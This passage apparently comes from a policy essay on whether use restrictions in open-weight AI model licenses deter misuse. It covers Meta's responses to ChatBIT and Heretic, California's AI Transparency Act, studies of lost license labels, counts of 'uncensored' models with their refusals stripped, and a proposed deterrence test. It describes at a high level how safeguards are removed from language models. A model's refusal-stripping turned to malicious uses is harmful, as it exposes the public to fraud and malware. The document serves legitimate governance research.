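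The researchers had named the model and themselves, so Meta did not need a fingerprint here. A Meta director said that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back as China's Military Makes Full Use of Meta* quotes another spokesperson, who called the alleged role of one outdated model "irrelevant" given China's own investment in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much with only 100,000 military dialogue records.

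She may well have been right about ChatBIT, but that doesn't help the case for the license. Meta had a clear ban on military use and a published admission, but no practical way to stop the researchers. A US court order would be hard to enforce against Chinese military institutes. Closed models do not fully solve this problem either. The OECD's *China Uses US AI Models to Enhance Military Capabilities* (July 2026) recorded that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

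Meta had more success with Heretic, a project that makes software for removing refusals from language models. In a statement reposted in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the project said it had removed all its Llama derivatives from its repositories after a company acting for Meta sent it a legal notice. If that account is accurate, Meta got uncensored models taken down without having to prove that it owned copyright in the weights or that anyone had accepted a contract.

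Heretic's response is close to what Contractor and colleagues predicted for companies. They observed that corporate lawyers check software licenses before anyone uses the software, and expected businesses to obey use restrictions to avoid expensive lawsuits. Henderson and Lemley accept that terms can persuade users to comply for this reason, since even a user who would win may not want to pay for the case. A weak legal claim can therefore still deter someone who is easy to find and has something to lose.

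### Whether courts should enforce them

Henderson and Lemley think it is mostly good that courts may refuse to enforce AI companies' terms, although they would like some narrow misuse clauses to survive. They object most to bans on using a model's outputs to train competitors. They expect companies to follow their commercial interests and enforce those bans before the ones that protect the public.

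Critics object to misuse clauses for several reasons. Researchers who test whether a model's safeguards can be removed may stop if the license forbids it, while criminals carry on. Blanket bans on medical uses could do harm if they became common. Companies also write their terms without the public debate that legislation is subject to. These critics would rather lawmakers prohibited harmful uses directly. The San Francisco suit illustrates the advantage, since the city could bring it under state law without relying on any license.

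The main drawback of their position, which they acknowledge, is that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning some harmful speech. A private license can prohibit hate speech or disinformation that Congress could not, so if courts refuse to enforce such clauses, US law may offer nothing in their place. Whether that is a loss depends on how much one trusts developers to decide what people may say with their models.

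Contractor and colleagues recognized that the wording of a clause affects whether anyone can enforce it. Their example was a software license requiring that the program "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Most users can convince themselves that they comply, which makes such a clause almost useless. It is harder for users to convince themselves that they comply with a clause against writing malware, and Henderson and Lemley think courts are more likely to enforce this kind of clause.

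Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, consider voiding problematic terms in AI companies' contracts and penalizing the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Such a rule would make it riskier for companies to attach a long list of doubtful restrictions just in case they deter someone.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California has made one kind of license term compulsory. As Henderson and Lemley describe it, the AI Transparency Act requires the AI developers it covers to put a hidden disclosure in the content their systems generate, so that others can identify and trace that content. A developer that licenses such a system to someone else must require by contract that the licensee preserve the system's ability to include the disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours,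 and the licensee must then stop using the system.

Ana was free to ignore breaches, but under the Act a covered developer that knows of a violation has to respond. The Act also requires the licensee to stop, so that duty should not depend on whether copyright protects the weights or whether the developer can prove a loss. A court could still ask whether federal copyright law overrides the state's rule, but that rule governs labeling content, which is very different from copying it.

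The Act does less about detection. Developers must revoke a license only when they know about the change, so they have little reason to look for changes. Someone who downloads an altered model from a stranger might also argue that they are not a licensee. Henderson and Lemley call the mandate a best-effort approach that gives people very little incentive to comply. The mandate also covers only the disclosure, so a user who leaves the disclosure in place and generates propaganda has not violated this part of the Act.

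## Evidence on compliance and deterrence

A use restriction can change behavior without a lawsuit if people know about it and choose to follow it. Researchers have measured how often license terms stay attached to a model when others build on it, and found that the terms usually get lost once the model goes into an application. There is much less evidence on whether people obey the terms, and hardly any on whether those who obey do so because of the license.

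### Labels from model to application

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licenses declared for models with those declared for the programs that use them. They searched GitHub for programs that used any of 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 likes. After checking that each program really called the model, they had 136,375 repositories, and they scanned the license and notice files in each one. They grouped RAILs, the Llama license and similar terms together as machine-learning licenses. Only 0.4% of the applications using a model with such a license had one too, and nearly all the others had permissive licenses.

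Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) later put the figure at 4.2% in *Don't Trust the Label*. One of their examples is StarCoder, BigCode's code-writing model, which has an OpenRAIL-M license. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known license, 314 had dropped the machine-learning label.

| | September 2025 study | July 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Popular models | Popular models that declare their training data |
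| What the researchers counted | Links between a model and an application | Chains from a dataset through a model to an application |
| Machine-learning license kept | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| Copyleft license kept | 25.3% | 39.0% |

The tenfold gap is probably due to differences between the samples rather than better behavior. Only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data, and their developers may be more or less careful than others. The later study also counts an application once for every dataset behind its model. One popular model lists 21 datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it alone could account for nearly 35,000 of the study's 232,270 chains. A few such models could change the average substantially.

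Copyleft licenses, such as the GNU General Public License, require people who share a modified program to keep the same license. Application developers keep copyleft license labels far more often than machine-learning license labels. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for checking copyleft for decades, while use restrictions have no precedent in standard license checkers.

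License labels usually seem to carry over when people turn one model into another. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models on Hugging Face and found that the labels differed in 15% of them. That rate covers all licenses, so the rate for use-restricted models could be higher or lower. Most changes were to looser terms. For example, the most common changes from the Gemma license were to Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Google requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its use restrictions.

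Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain much of the pattern. About 30% of derivative models have documentation that contains the phrase "automatically generated" or a close variant, so many people who upload derivatives may never have thought about the license.

### What a missing label means

A missing label doesn't show that anyone misused a model. For example, a harmless translation program might omit the Llama license, while someone committing fraud with a model might keep every notice in place.

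It doesn't always show a breach either. The label on a GitHub repository normally describes the program's own code, and many programs contain no weights because they download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them. If Dan publishes a program that fetches Ana's model from her own page, his users receive the model from her, with her terms, whatever license he chose for his code. He has arguably not shared the model, so the pass-through requirement may not apply. It does apply if he puts the weights in his repository or runs the model as a web service. Jewitt and colleagues recognize that an application's code can have a different license from the model, provided the developer includes the model's terms.

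Estimates of how often licenses are breached depend heavily on legal assumptions. In a 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues classed 35.5% of links between models and applications as violations, using compatibility rules they had extended to cover machine-learning licenses. The European Commission's compatibility rules, written for conventional licenses, gave 3.2%.

Developers also neglect the much easier duty to include a permissive license's text and notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the permissively labeled models it audited lacked the license text. Even when a model came with the right documents, only 5.75% of applications kept its notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the applications included both a license text and a copyright notice for their own code. Developers lose the paperwork for models in general, so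 the lost RAIL labels don't show that they reject use restrictions.

Ordinary software has a similar pattern. In *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders*, Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) examined five collections of software packages and found that packages had looser licenses than the components they relied on in roughly 12% to 57% of cases, depending on the collection. A typical case was an MIT-licensed package that used an Apache 2.0 component. They note that giving a package a looser license does not necessarily violate the component's license.

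Losing the license label still weakens a use restriction, because later users may not know about the restriction and so won't be deterred by it. Someone who finds StarCoder inside an MIT-labeled program has little reason to look for a ban on giving medical advice.

### Forbidden uses in real projects

Few researchers have checked whether people use models in forbidden ways. Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues came closest in *Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026). They looked at 173 open-source projects in fields such as health care, finance and autonomous driving, and found 45 that used a model to make automated decisions. They judged that 25 of these may have broken a model's terms.

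Most of those cases involved closed models such as GPT. Under clauses against unlicensed professional practice, the study's table lists Llama for six projects and Gemma for two, but according to the text, all the potential violations involved proprietary models. Even if the table is right, source code can't show whether a licensed doctor supervises a medical tool. The study is therefore weak evidence that up to eight projects breached an open-weight model's terms, and it can't be used to estimate a general rate of violations.

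*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 98 "uncensored" open models behind 52 web applications and reported that 25 of the models were being used in violation of their licenses. That figure leaves out violations of behavioral-use clauses because the paper's license table sorts licenses only by whether they allow commercial use. The table puts the Llama and Gemma terms in a middle category, and no use under them was counted as a violation, even though many of the applications offered sexual role-play, which Google's policy largely forbids.

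By Lin and colleagues' count, the operators of nearly half of the 52 applications ignored a ban on commercial use, which is about as clear as a license term can be. A few of those cases may be debatable because some of the applications were free. Operators who ignore such a simple rule seem unlikely to study a list of forbidden uses.

### Uncensored models and their uses

Uncensored models are easier to count than forbidden uses because people publish them openly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026, lists 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and another 8,164 compressed copies, most of which other people made. At least 1,055 accounts published originals.

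The report also lists 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. 10a Labs, an AI security company, classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all applications.

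The 25% figure is uncertain because a language model sorted the applications in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. In a smaller sample, two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 open-source applications by hand and found 14 (6%) designed for malicious services. The two teams defined malice differently, and 10a Labs searched for types of application as well as model names, which may have turned up more of the worst applications. Both teams looked only at public code, so they missed private tools, and neither could see what people did with the programs.

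Some of these models come from families with use restrictions. According to 10a Labs, 57% of the uncensored models derived from Western developers' models. Of those with a known origin, 52% came from Llama and 17% from Gemma. If the models of unknown origin follow the same pattern, the two families account for about 39% of all the uncensored models (0.57 × 0.69). Gemma 4 came out after the data collection ended, so all the Gemma derivatives must have come from models under Google's old terms.

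The 39% figure shows that use restrictions have not prevented a large public supply of uncensored models, but it does not measure how often licenses are violated. Each version of Llama has its own acceptable use policy, and 10a Labs counted all versions together. Google's clause on safety filters may not cover refusals. Calculated the same way, the share for Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models, most of which have no behavioral-use clauses, is also about 39%.

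The tie does not show whether the restrictions make a difference, because 10a Labs does not give the total number of derivatives for each family. Suppose Llama and Gemma accounted for 60% of all derivative models, and Qwen and Mistral for 20%. People would then be uncensoring the restricted models at a third of the rate of the unrestricted ones, which might indicate deterrence. If the shares were reversed, they would be uncensoring the restricted models at three times the rate.

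### Why copies outlast a takedown

Removing an uncensored model from its original page does not remove the copies. Each copy works without the original and is often in another person's account or on another site. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they called uncensored had spread from Hugging Face to five other hosting platforms, although they counted some models that nobody had trained to refuse. To remove a popular model, a licensor would have to find each copy and persuade each host to delete it, and it still could not reach the copies on people's own computers.

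The number of copies per model varies widely around the average. One publisher's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while everyone else's originals averaged fewer than two. Some obscure models probably have no copies, so a takedown could remove them from public view.

Makers of compressed copies are also a better target for licensors than publishers of the original models. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, so a licensor would reach more files by pursuing them than by pursuing a thousand publishers one at a time. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had posted. 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models survive elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

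### The deterrence claim

A license deters someone only if the penalty they expect for breaking it outweighs what they gain. The expected penalty is the chance that the licensor finds them and acts, multiplied by the money, time and reputation they would then lose. The gain is the advantage of the forbidden use over the best permitted alternative.

Compliance with a restrictive license may not reduce harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company would save $50,000 by using a restricted model in a way its license forbids. If the company sees a 2% chance of a dispute costing $1 million, the expected penalty is $20,000, so the license doesn't deter it. If an Apache 2.0 model would do the job almost as well, breaking the license might save only $5,000. That is less than the expected penalty, so the company complies and uses the Apache model, but if its plan was harmful, it can still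 carry it out with that model.

Users have many alternatives to models with use restrictions. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licenses. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored model, built from a Mistral model, for its paid service. The company did not need Llama or Gemma, though the license may have had nothing to do with its choice.

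Companies are the most likely group to comply, since even a weak legal claim can deter them. But direct evidence is scarce, and there seems to be no published survey of whether companies have rejected a model or changed a product because of a behavioral-use clause. McDuff and colleagues conducted four interviews, all with licensors. They also reported in 2025 that people made 308 licenses with the RAIL generator in 14 months, which again measures licensors' interest.

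Hobbyists gain less from breaking a license, perhaps some convenience or popularity, but they also risk little. No developer had sued over misuse as of 2025, and the usual worst case is losing a page or an account. More than a thousand accounts have published uncensored models where any licensor could find them, so their owners either expect no serious penalty or don't think they are breaking any rules, and those using Qwen models often aren't.

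People who publish uncensored models seem to be influenced more by how easy the models are to make than by legal terms. Before late 2025, they published about 89 original uncensored models a month. After someone released a program that automated the work, the rate rose to about 338 a month. The program accounted for only about half of the new models in early 2026, so something else was also increasing the supply. The licenses of existing models had not become looser, and they did not prevent the increase.

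A license can still influence a careful person. Young (2026), who studied how well models resist having their refusals removed, withheld five Gemma 2 derivatives because Google's policy may forbid sharing them, although similar ones were already public.

License terms are least likely to deter criminals. A fraudster already risks prison and hides their identity to avoid it, so a possible contract claim adds almost nothing to the expected penalty. The same is true of any use that the law punishes more severely than the license does. The license itself can therefore deter only a fairly narrow group of identifiable people and companies that want to do something legal that the license forbids, such as building a military product.

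### How to test it

Google's change of license allows a better test. If the old Gemma terms deterred people from making uncensored versions, such versions should make up a larger share of Gemma 4's derivatives than of earlier Gemma models' derivatives.

A simple before-and-after comparison for Gemma would be misleading, because removing refusals became easier at around the same time. Researchers could correct for this by measuring the change over the same months for Qwen, whose license stayed permissive. If the uncensored share rose by ten percentage points for Gemma and eight for Qwen, Gemma's new license could explain at most about two points. That estimate could still be wrong, since Gemma 4 may attract different users or have refusals that are harder to remove.

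Such a test would cover only the publishing of uncensored models. To learn whether the terms affect companies, researchers would have to ask the companies' lawyers and engineers which models they rejected, why, and what they used instead.
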